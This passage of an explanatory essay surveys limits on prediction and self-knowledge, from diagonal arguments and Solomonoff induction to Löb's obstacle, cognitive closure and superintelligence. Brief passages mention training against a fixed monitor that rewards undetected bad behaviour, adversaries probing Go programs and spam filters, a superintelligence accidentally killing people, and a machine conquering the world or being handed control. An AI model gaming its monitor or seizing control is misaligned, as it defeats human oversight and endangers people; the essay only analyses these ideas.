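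Belot goes further and proves that failure is "typical" in a topological sense. Roughly, whatever the weather has been so far, an adversary can always continue it in a way that spoils the forecaster's record, and can do so again and again. Failure can be typical in this sense and still have probability zero. For example, a forecaster who says "50%" before every toss of a fair coin will, with probability one, be well calibrated in the long run, yet Belot's theorem covers this forecaster too. Belot accepts that the result poses no special problem for practical statisticians. He is arguing against the view that rationality requires people to be certain of their own success.

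The adversary must also see each forecast before choosing the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that if it can't, a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on every sequence, with probability one. But calibration is a weak standard, since someone who says "50%" every day meets it in the long run on 1, 0, 1, 0, ... while missing the pattern.

### Prediction by committee

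A predictor can cover many possible patterns by combining many hypotheses. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed combining every hypothesis that a program can express. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts with a weighted average and starts by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, so bad hypotheses soon count for little. If the data come from any computable source, its predictions converge on the correct probabilities.

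Solomonoff induction avoids the diagonal construction only because no program can carry it out. If one could, an opponent could run that program and reverse each prediction to produce a computable sequence that Solomonoff induction fails to learn, which would contradict the guarantee that it learns every computable sequence. The obstacle is that some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general procedure can identify them all.

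The mathematician Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous by allowing programs that may stop producing output. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why this is not enough. A program can approximate the resulting predictions ever more closely in the long run, but it can never compute how close it is. Anyone using a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program can determine when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and the diagonal construction gives a sequence it cannot predict. If no program can, then no computer can carry out the method. Sterkenburg points out that every computable approximation loses the one property that made Solomonoff induction ideal, though some researchers treat it as an ideal for machine learning to approach.

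A committee can do very well against a narrower class of rivals. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, combines all the primitive-recursive predictors. These are programs that fix the length of every loop before starting it, and therefore always finish. They are far more powerful than any predictor with a fixed amount of memory, and a program can list them all. Leshem's predictor adds them to its committee one at a time and reduces a member's weight as its errors mount. If the predictors on the list have the numbers e = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the committee's expected number of mistakes over N rounds exceeds that of predictor e by at most

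e(e + 1)/2 + √N × [ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43]

once predictor e has joined. For predictor 10 and a million rounds, this comes to about 5,400 extra mistakes, or roughly 0.5% of the rounds. The bound holds for every possible sequence, including one from an opponent who has a copy of the committee.

The committee matches every primitive-recursive predictor, but it cannot itself be primitive-recursive, or the diagonal construction would produce a primitive-recursive sequence that defeated it. Leshem also proves that no computable predictor can match every computable predictor in the same way. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence on which its expected error rate is at least one in three while some computable rival makes no errors. Leshem constructs another sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while the error rate of a committee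 with suitably ordered members shrinks towards zero.

### Ten mistakes for 1,024 rules

The diagonal construction lets the opponent follow any rule. If the opponent must instead follow one rule from a known, finite list, some predictor is guaranteed to make very few mistakes.

The halving algorithm keeps every rule that has been right so far and guesses whatever the majority of them predict. When the guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the algorithm strikes them off. If there are K rules at the start, at most K/2ᴹ remain after M mistakes. The true rule always survives, so K/2ᴹ is at least 1, which means that

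M ≤ log₂ K

With 1,024 rules, the algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes, and doubling the number of rules raises that limit by only one. Putnam's method, which follows the first surviving rule on the list instead of taking a vote, can make 1,023 mistakes because each mistake may eliminate only one rule.

The halving algorithm is also a predictor, so some sequence makes it wrong at every step. None of its 1,024 rules generates that sequence, and by the eleventh mistake it has eliminated them all. The algorithm can then report that none of its rules was correct, even though it could not have avoided the mistakes.

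This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true rule must be on the list, and the sequence must contain no noise, since a single random error could eliminate the true rule. (Leshem's committee tolerates noise because it reduces members' weights instead of eliminating them, which is partly why its bound grows with √N.) The algorithm must also be given the right answer after each guess and have time to run all the rules. With a list of every rule that fits in 100 bits, it makes at most 100 mistakes, but the list has about 10³⁰ entries. The bound limits the number of mistakes, not when they occur. Two rules can give the same predictions for a million steps and then differ, so the tenth mistake may come after a very long run of correct predictions.

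No method can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes for every set of 1,024 rules, and the diagonal construction proves it. Suppose the rules are all the possible strings of ten bits, each followed by zeros. For any predictor, one of these strings differs from its predictions in all ten places. More computation beforehand wouldn't help, because all 1,024 rules fit the information the predictor starts with, and only the observed bits can rule any of them out.

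A predictor that may abstain can avoid all mistakes by guessing only when all the surviving rules agree. If it sees the answer even when it abstains, it abstains at most 1,023 times. But in many real cases, nobody learns the answer until someone acts. For example, somebody eventually has to take a new drug to find out whether it is safe for people.

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025), a LessWrong forum post, applies a similar idea to AI that far surpasses humans. It argues that people mostly learn how to do things by trying them, so a superintelligence attempting something radically new would have no existing knowledge to draw on. It might, for instance, accidentally kill people in an experiment with physics that humans could not understand. One commenter replied that existing data probably contain enough unused know-how to determine the outcomes of many untried actions. Another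 expected mistakes almost to disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because a superintelligence could fit simulations to its data. Simulating a million identical parts requires the properties of only one, so a small amount of data can be enough to simulate a large system.

Both commenters are in effect saying that knowledge of the world eliminates most of the possible rules in advance. That is plausible for chemistry or engineering, where the same few laws apply everywhere, and it could make the number of necessary mistakes very small, but not zero. The halving algorithm's guarantee is much less useful if the first mistake can be fatal. The second commenter also made an exception for still smarter superintelligences, since simulating one would amount to building it.

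### Whether anyone plays the opponent

Most of the world does not respond to predictions. A forecast does not change the weather, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the weather followed the one sequence that defeats a particular forecaster. A hundred fair coin tosses have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 10³⁰, of matching the first hundred steps of that sequence. For data from a computable source whose statistics stay the same over time, Leshem proves that the committee of primitive-recursive predictors does as well in the long run as any predictor could, except on a set of sequences with probability zero.

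The diagonal construction requires an opponent who learns each guess in time to respond and is free to do so. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson discusses an old argument that nobody can predict a person's choices, because a person who heard the prediction could defy it. He replies that the predictor can seal the prediction in an envelope until afterwards. The predictor also doesn't need to be vastly more powerful than the mind it predicts. In the theory of computation, a program that may take n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. For the same reason, the opponent needs only slightly more computing power than the predictor.

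People are not very good at defeating a predictor unaided. Aaronson wrote a program that had users press the G and H keys in any order they liked, and predicted each key from what had followed similar patterns before. It was right about 70% of the time. Choosing keys by coin toss would have reduced its accuracy to 50%, and a user who could run the program in their head could have reduced it to zero by always pressing the other key.

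An opponent's job is much easier when the predictor is software, because anyone with a copy can run it in advance and search for inputs that it gets wrong. Researchers have done this by training opponents against Go programs. Even without a copy, a spammer can send messages to a filter until one gets through. Unlike the diagonal opponent, these opponents do not need to win at every step, only often enough to be worth the trouble. Developers can also create such an opponent by accident when they train a system against a fixed monitor, because the training rewards any bad behaviour that scores well and that the monitor misses.

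## Truths a mind cannot know about itself

The diagonal construction needs an opponent who reacts to each guess, but a statement about the mind considering it can create a blind spot without one. In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore gave the example "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." This could easily be true, since people forget things, but Moore could not sensibly believe it. Anyone else could believe the same thing about him.

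### Sorensen's blindspots

In the 1980s, the philosopher Roy Sorensen named such statements "blindspots". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* defines a blindspot as a consistent proposition toward which a thinker cannot hold a particular attitude, such as knowledge or belief. For example, I can hope that "I am a poet but do not know it" is true, but I cannot know that it is. Dodd (2015) stresses in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots* that a blindspot is specific to one individual at one time. Next year I may well know that I was a poet this year and did not know it.

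Sorensen's blindspots are propositions, while blind spots in the broader sense are sets of cases. Moore's sentence can mean "p, and I have no belief about p", which describes ignorance, or "p, and I believe that p is false", which describes a mistake. The second reading connects the two kinds of blind spot, because every unnoticed mistake has a corresponding proposition of that form. For example, a classifier that sorts animals by colour might label a white dog "cat". To the extent that the classifier has beliefs, the proposition "this is a dog, but I believe it is a cat" is then true of it and is one of its blindspots.

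However, only the combination is unknowable. Someone who makes the classifier's mistake can look again and learn that the animal is a dog. They then stop believing it is a cat, and the combined statement becomes false. So nobody can know that a specific belief of theirs is false while still holding it, but this does not make any mistake permanent.

### The Church–Fitch proof

A short proof extends the idea from one thinker to all thinkers. The logician Alonzo Church sent it to Frederic Fitch in 1945 as an anonymous referee, and Fitch published it in 1963, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002).

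Let Kp mean that someone knows p at some time, and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". The proof assumes that anyone who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q, and that nobody can know something false. It starts by supposing that someone knows "p, and nobody ever knows p".

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Assumption |
| 2 | Kp ∧ K¬Kp | From 1, because knowing both together means knowing each |
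| 3 | ¬Kp | From the second half of 2, because whatever someone knows is true |
| 4 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | The first half of 2 together with 3, a contradiction |
| 5 | ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | The assumption in 1 must be false |
| 6 | ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Steps 1 to 5 use only logical principles, so 5 holds necessarily |

Suppose Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, and nobody ever knows this. Then "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" is a truth that no mind can know, however powerful. This proves something like the shared-limit claim, but the limit is strange because someone could have counted the hairs, which would have made the combined statement false. The limit also doesn't require anyone to be wrong. A person asked whether the number was even can reply that they don't know, so this is a known gap.

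Church himself doubted the first assumption because "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024) explain in *Unknowable Truths* that he thought someone might believe two things together without believing either separately. The philosopher Timothy Williamson added that distraction or sudden death can stop even a clever person from drawing an inference. Williamson's own version of the argument avoids the assumption, but Goodsell and colleagues find its premises just as contentious and offer new arguments for the same conclusion. The dispute matters most to philosophers who hold that every truth is knowable, since the conclusion that some truths are unknowable is not much of a surprise to anyone else.

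### Knowing that there is a mistake somewhere

If Kp means "I know p", the same proof shows that I cannot know "p, and I don't know p", though another person can often know this about me. Suppose a teacher tells a class that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday that there will be a test next week, and that the students will not know the day in advance. If there has been no test by Thursday, the announcement can be true only if the test is on Friday and the students don't know it. That is a blindspot for the students, so they can no longer be sure of the announcement. The teacher's colleagues don't have this blindspot, so they can conclude that the test is on Friday. Sorensen infers that perfectly logical thinkers with the same information can disagree, because they have different blindspots.

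A mind also cannot know that a particular belief it currently holds is mistaken. Evidence may convince a colleague that I am wrong about the colour of a polar bear's skin, but if the same evidence convinces me, I change my mind and no longer hold the mistaken belief. This is a logical reason to have someone else check one's work, although the other person may miss the mistake too.

A thinker can also know that it is wrong somewhere without being able to say where. In 1952, the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface to a textbook for its errors, and the 1982 reprint contains three pages of corrections. D. C. Makinson turned this kind of apology into the preface paradox. Wilder had good reason to believe each statement in the book, but also to believe that at least one was false, and these beliefs cannot all be true.

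Sorensen treats the apology as a long "either/or" statement: either my first statement is false and I believe it, or my second is false and I believe it, and so on through the book. Each part is a blindspot for the author, but the whole statement is not. Suppose a book makes 300 independent statements, and the author is 99% sure of each one. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the author should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. Many philosophers conclude that it can be rational to believe each of many statements without believing that they are all true. Henry Kyburg drew the same conclusion from a similar puzzle about lotteries.

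Knowing this gives the author a good reason to hire a proofreader and to avoid relying on any conclusion that requires all 300 statements to be true, even though the author still does not know what to correct.

### Gödel's theorems and Lucas's argument

Mathematics has a counterpart to Moore's sentence. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check whether a proof follows them. Kurt Gödel proved the first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. By this theorem, any consistent formal system that contains elementary arithmetic has a sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove, as Raatikainen explains in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

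Gödel found a way to express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. He used this to construct, for a system F, a sentence G that is equivalent to "F cannot prove G". If F could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

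Another system can prove G, such as F with G added as an axiom, but that larger system has its own unprovable sentence. The existence claim therefore holds for formal systems, though no single sentence is unprovable in all of them. F also makes no mistake about G, since it proves neither G nor its negation. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G", so if it could prove its own consistency, it could also prove G. F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

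In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the first theorem shows that people are not machines. He held that any machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", a claim that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes and disputes. In his view, a machine therefore cannot prove its own sentence G, but a person can see that G is true. If Lucas is right, people are free of a limit that affects every machine, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out, nobody can build a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument, and Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* notes that people keep proposing it.

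The usual reply is that a person can see that G is true only by assuming that F is consistent, and F can also prove that G is true if F is consistent. People may have good reasons to think a small set of axioms is consistent, but not a system complex enough to represent a whole human mind, and people often contradict themselves. Critics such as the philosopher David Lewis hold that people have Gödel sentences of their own. The medieval philosopher John Buridan gave a simple example of a similar sentence: "You do not believe this sentence." It is true exactly when the reader doesn't believe it, so an onlooker can tell whether it is true, but the reader cannot correctly believe it.

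### An agent that wants to trust its own proofs

A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits how far a formal system can vouch for itself. Write □p for "F can prove p". Löb's theorem is that

if F proves □p → p, then F proves p.

The formula □p → p means that p is true if F can prove it. Even if F proves only truths, it can prove this formula only for statements that it can also prove. If it proved the formula for "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that any sufficiently strong reasoner that accepts the formula for every p, and so trusts all its own proofs, is therefore inconsistent.

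Suppose an AI agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and is considering building a successor with the same rule and axioms. Before switching the successor on, it tries to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, so it cannot give the successor general approval in advance. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But if every successor did the same, each generation could prove less than the one before.

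A tiling agent is one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls such an agent's inability to establish trust in those versions the Löbian obstacle. An agent that rewrites its own code has the same problem. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), it cannot even confirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

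Several proposals partly avoid the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. It also discusses two earlier ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's power to prove things falls below a fixed level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead assumes that agents have strong evidence for their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem does not follow in this logic, but the agents lack general confidence in their own beliefs.

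The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its own reliability, not how reliable it is. A successor might never make a mistake even if its predecessor could not prove that it wouldn't. People rely on their own reasoning without proof that it is sound.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that settles for probabilities can trust itself more. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them as it learns more theorems. For example, if it has no quick way to calculate a distant digit of pi, it learns to assign about a 10% probability to the digit being 7.

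"Logical Induction" treats the probability its algorithm assigns to a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm kept making the same kind of mistake, a trader who could spot the pattern quickly enough could profit from it indefinitely. The algorithm prevents this by simulating many traders and setting prices that they cannot exploit.

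The algorithm can also handle a sentence that works like the diagonal opponent. One example is a sentence that is true if the algorithm gives it a probability below 80% on a certain day, and false otherwise. A reasoner that could only give such sentences a probability of 0% or 100% would be wrong every time. The algorithm learns to give them probabilities closer and closer to 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you become confident that you won't, you have a reason to believe it, so you end up very close to 80%. The algorithm still cannot tell whether a particular sentence will be true, but its probability reflects that uncertainty, and no efficient trader can find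 a bias in it.

If its axioms are consistent, the algorithm also learns to expect no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even when that length grows extremely fast from day to day. But its probability that no proof of any length contains a contradiction stays below 100%, even in the limit. It generally defers to its future judgement too. If it learns that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 95%. The exception is paradoxical sentences about its own future probabilities, where its current estimate can sometimes be better than its later one.

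Garrabrant and colleagues call the method "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, does not choose actions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, which may take a very long time to arrive. At any given time, it can be badly wrong about a particular statement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines agents that do choose actions and can modify themselves. It finds that an agent's error in predicting its future choice carries over into its decision about modifying itself, but does not grow. The error stops being an obstacle only if it shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

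### Scriven's predictor and avoider

Another supposed limit concerns predicting someone who does not want to be predictable. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a predictor and an avoider. The avoider chooses among several options and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it gets. For example, if one option is worth 10 to the avoider and another is worth 7, surprising the predictor must be worth more than 3. The avoider also knows all the information the predictor uses and has time to work out what follows from it.

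Suppose this information implies that the avoider will choose A. The avoider works this out too and chooses B, so the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. Sealing the prediction in an envelope does not help, because the avoider can calculate it. The predictor can succeed if the avoider is mistaken about what the predictor knows. With n options, the avoider can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong, since it has to choose one option.

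In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough computing power. The predictor needs enough to finish its calculation, or its failure shows only that it needed more. The avoider needs enough to reproduce that calculation. But the amount each needs depends on how much calculating the other does, so it may be impossible for both to have enough.

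Suppose, for example, that the predictor and the avoider must each do at least one more step than the other to finish. A predictor that can do 101 steps beats an avoider that can do 100, and an avoider that can do 102 beats that predictor. No pair of numbers lets both finish, because each number would have to be larger than the other. An avoider with no limit could always outlast a limited predictor, but if the predictor had no limit either, neither would ever finish.

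Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider it cannot predict. They reject the stronger conclusion that some avoider can escape every predictor. Scriven compares the argument with Gödel's theorem, but the theorem has the weaker form, since each system has its own unprovable sentence, which another system can prove. So the outcome depends on whether the predictor or the avoider can do more calculation, unless the predictor can keep some of its information secret.

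### From Gödel to dangerous AI

Some writers infer limits on AI directly from Gödel's theorem. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, counts incompleteness among the "strict bounds on algorithmic intelligence" and connects it with AI systems' trouble with multi-step reasoning. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) lists other results that draw on Gödel and Alan Turing, including arguments that nobody can contain a superintelligence and that hallucination is unavoidable in a certain formal model. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, offering Gödel's theorem only as a "historical analogy" and making clear that its own results do not follow from it.

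The first problem with this step is that a neural network is not a formal system in the theorem's sense. It has no axioms or rules of inference, and turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on its weights. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and a language model may assert something in one conversation and deny it in another. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* claims to cover neural networks, but acknowledges that they are not theories in the classical sense. It therefore needs a proof separate from Gödel's that its result applies to them.

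A related result does apply to every program, including a neural network. No program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about whole numbers. A program that must always answer "yes" or "no", with no way to express doubt, has a real blind spot because it will get some of these questions wrong without warning. A program that may also answer "I don't know" can avoid every mistake, but only by giving that answer to some questions that have a definite answer. The same line of work shows that no general method can check every program for every kind of fault.

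The second problem is that the questions a system cannot answer need not matter to anyone. The sentence G is about whether a proof exists in F, and nothing in Gödel's theorem connects it with driving a car or prescribing a drug. The clearest exception is whether a system can trust its own proofs, which would matter to an agent that had to prove its successor safe before switching it on. Most failures that worry people are different. If a program overlooks a tumour on a scan, a doctor or another program could still find it, and the mistake is much more likely to come from the training data than from a limit on what can be proved.

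## Whether some ideas are closed to minds of a given kind

A formal system can state the sentence it cannot prove, but a mind may lack the concepts it needs even to state some ideas. A monkey has no concept of an electron, and presumably no amount of teaching would give it one. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls this "cognitive closure". A type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may grasp things that are closed to rats, and humans may grasp things that are closed to monkeys. A property that a mind cannot grasp is still real, just as ultraviolet light is real although human eyes cannot see it.

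McGinn drew on earlier work by the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky separates "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. Fodor argued in 1983 that any finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts it cannot think. He called this "epistemic boundedness". His argument does not depend on how the mind came about, so it applies to AI systems as well.

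Closure does not always produce a blind spot. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, but it might notice events it could not explain and remain permanently puzzled by them, so it would know that it was missing something. The monkey does not notice that it lacks the concept of an electron. As Dennett (1991) points out in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Even so, the monkey makes a mistake only when it has to act on something that electrons explain, such as whether to touch a live wire.

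A mind can also have a blind spot because it lacks an idea it could later learn. Before germ theory, doctors went from autopsies to maternity wards with unwashed hands, unaware that they were carrying disease. People later acquired the concept the doctors lacked, but too late for the patients who had died. For safety, the concepts a system has when it acts matter more than the ones it could eventually form.

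### The argument from evolution

The usual argument that some ideas are closed to humans compares people with other animals. Rats might memorise one short maze in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers, but however long they train, they cannot work out the next turn in a longer one, because they lack the concept of a prime. Humans are also products of evolution, so there should be ideas that they cannot grasp either. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, considers this a "truism". The genes that let people grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that whatever equips the mind for some ideas likewise rules out others.

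*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) discusses another reason, from the psychologist Steven Pinker, to think some ideas are closed to human minds. He argues that our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children, so natural selection did not favor devoting resources to a brain that could.

This supports the existence claim, and Chomsky is careful not to go further. He defines mysteries relative to a kind of organism. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways people can match only with instruments, if at all, and a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple. The comparison with rats is not evidence that there is a problem no mind can solve.

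We may not even learn much about humans from the comparison. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which have rigid limits, while humans may be more like general-purpose computers. The two kinds of machine are historically related, but a general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory. The main dispute is whether human thought crossed a similar threshold when people acquired language and mathematics. If it did, we can't infer much about our own limits from a rat's.

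### Consciousness as a test case

McGinn's example of a closed problem is how the brain produces conscious experience. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that people can never form the concept of that property. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. Observing the brain shows them things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks no such thing could explain an experience.

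Scientists form concepts of things they cannot observe, but McGinn argues that they do this by extending what they can observe, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. Explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts, so he concludes that this method never leads to the missing property.

He infers that greater intelligence would not help a mind that still formed its concepts from perception and introspection. He calls a problem relatively closed if some other kind of mind could solve it, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. Most closed problems are probably only relatively closed, since armadillos cannot do arithmetic but people can. He leaves open whether the problem of consciousness is relatively or absolutely closed. If every possible mind must form its concepts from perception and introspection, the problem is absolutely closed, and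 the shared-limit claim is true. But a mind that could think about brains as people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might solve it easily.

In his review of the book in which McGinn developed the argument, Dennett agreed that some things might forever defy human understanding, but objected that McGinn had given up on consciousness without examining the concepts scientists were developing. McGinn wrote that an explanation would need a level of description between experience and the brain's hardware. Dennett replied that this was an excellent description of the software level, where AI researchers and many psychologists already worked.

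He also asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. The monkey does not qualify, because it does not understand the question. McGinn also thinks that people blind from birth cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and that humans cannot grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. Dennett answered that McGinn had assumed these limits without arguing for them.

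This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who needs a question that people can understand with an answer that they never could. The general claim that some ideas are closed to some minds needs much less, since a monkey that understands neither the question nor the answer still lacks the idea. Philosophers also still disagree about whether Dennett's own solution, a description of the brain's software, would explain experience, though McGinn himself concedes that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

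### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any ideas are closed to humans. In *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), an interview with Naval, he starts from Alan Turing's discovery that one general-purpose computer can perform any computation that another can. Aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but they could not compute anything that ours could not in principle. Deutsch holds that explanation is universal too, so a person can in principle understand whatever any other mind can. He told Harris (2016) in *Surviving the Cosmos* that the reach of human knowledge is unlimited, but that nothing guarantees civilisation will survive.

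When asked about consciousness, Deutsch said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" (*Is Science Infinite?*, Scientific American). This claim is hard to test, because someone could always decide that a permanent mystery was not worth understanding.

Chomsky replies that something infinite can still be limited. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek. A mind could likewise go on making discoveries forever within a restricted range. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from endless progress that nothing is out of reach. Dennett argues against Chomsky and Fodor that people who can understand every sentence of their language should be able to understand the sentences that explain consciousness. Chomsky's reply weakens this argument too, because the explanation might need words for concepts that people cannot form.

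Chomsky's reply is weaker against Deutsch's argument from computers, which relies on one universal machine being able to imitate any other. But imitation may not be enough for understanding. With enough paper, a person could carry out every step of an alien's reasoning and reach the right answer without knowing what it meant. A computer also needs someone to supply its program, whereas an explainer has to come up with the explanation.

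A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that limited memory restricts which theories a person can entertain, so a limit on quantity is in effect a limit on kind. Someone who read a page a minute, 16 hours a day, for 80 years would read about 28 million pages. If the shortest statement of a theory filled 100 million pages, no individual could read it all, let alone understand it. The contributor adds that people cannot wipe and reload their brains, so some innate structure may constrain them permanently.

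### Minds with tools

Dennett, and Boudry and colleagues, both think that arguments for ideas being closed to human minds go wrong by considering only a single brain without help. Most people cannot do long division in their heads, but they can with a pencil. Detectors turn X-rays and gravitational waves into something people can see or hear, and computers run climate models that nobody could work through by hand. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but the scientific community as a whole does.

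Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago, notice that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that such creatures will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. They would have been wrong. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people came to understand both by developing mathematics and instruments and pooling what they knew.

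Boudry and colleagues also distinguish being unable to represent something from being unable to grasp it intuitively. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they cannot picture it as they can a cube. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman, one of its leading experts, said that nobody understood it. Intuition can improve with practice, and experienced physicists can often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation.

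A third limit is being unable to find an answer that one could state and check.

| Limit | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot represent | A monkey and the electron | Strong for other animals, but no established case for people with tools |
| Cannot find | A proof that nobody has discovered | Common, but often temporary |
| Cannot grasp intuitively | The shape of a tesseract | Strong for people, but they can still calculate correctly |

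Boudry and colleagues accuse McGinn of mixing up the first and third limits. McGinn describes intense confusion about the mind and the brain, then concludes that the correct theory is inaccessible. Quantum mechanics confused people just as much, and they found a theory that works. This is a strong objection to using confusion as evidence, but it is slightly unfair to McGinn's 1989 paper, whose argument from perception and introspection is about which concepts people can form at all.

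Neither side can easily show whether any ideas are closed to people with tools. The history of science records only ideas that people could reach. Believers in closure cannot describe an unreachable idea in any detail, because doing so would require largely grasping it. Boudry and colleagues want them to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people any closer to a solution. Hardly anyone could meet that standard even if closure were real, so failure to meet it is weak evidence against closure. Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of reality may stay out of reach, but they expect researchers to slow down gradually rather than stop suddenly.

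### Two results that computers found

Two results in mathematics show how hard it is for a mind to tell which of these limits it faces. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Neither he nor the logician Alfred Tarski could settle the question. In 1996, EQP, a theorem-proving program written by William McCune, proved that the equations are enough.

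So a bounded mind could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for about 60 years. The problem was also not closed to people in McGinn's sense, since they had the concepts needed to pose it. They might have found a proof later.

The second case gives clearer evidence that people can follow what a machine finds. In 2022, DeepMind's AI system AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. For four-by-four matrices in an arithmetic that has only 0 and 1, it found a method that takes 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the best method people knew, which dated from 1969. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer cut AlphaTensor's method for five-by-five matrices in the same arithmetic from 96 multiplications to 95.

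A real test of closure would require a machine to solve a problem in a way that people could not follow even with years of help, and neither result meets that requirement. The results also leave open whether some other problem is beyond every mind, but they are a good reason not to treat decades of human failure on a problem as a sign that it is.

### Whether human trade-offs bind machines

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that becoming better at one thing often makes a mind worse at another, so no mind can be good at everything. Even if someone built a machine 100 times smarter than people at every human task, he argues, it would still lose many contests. An ordinary chess player could beat it if it had only a king and pawns. Great human players would probably beat it consistently at the strategy game Starcraft if they had a 30-second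 head start. A lone machine trying to conquer the world would be in a far worse position, because it would face all of humanity with hardly any resources.

One reader replied that a plan that works in any weather does not need a forecast, and another that people might simply hand over control. In any case, Hoel's examples concern power, not understanding. The machine playing chess with only a king and pawns may see exactly why it is losing, and Hoel himself says that a superintelligence would know it could not win, so this is a known gap.

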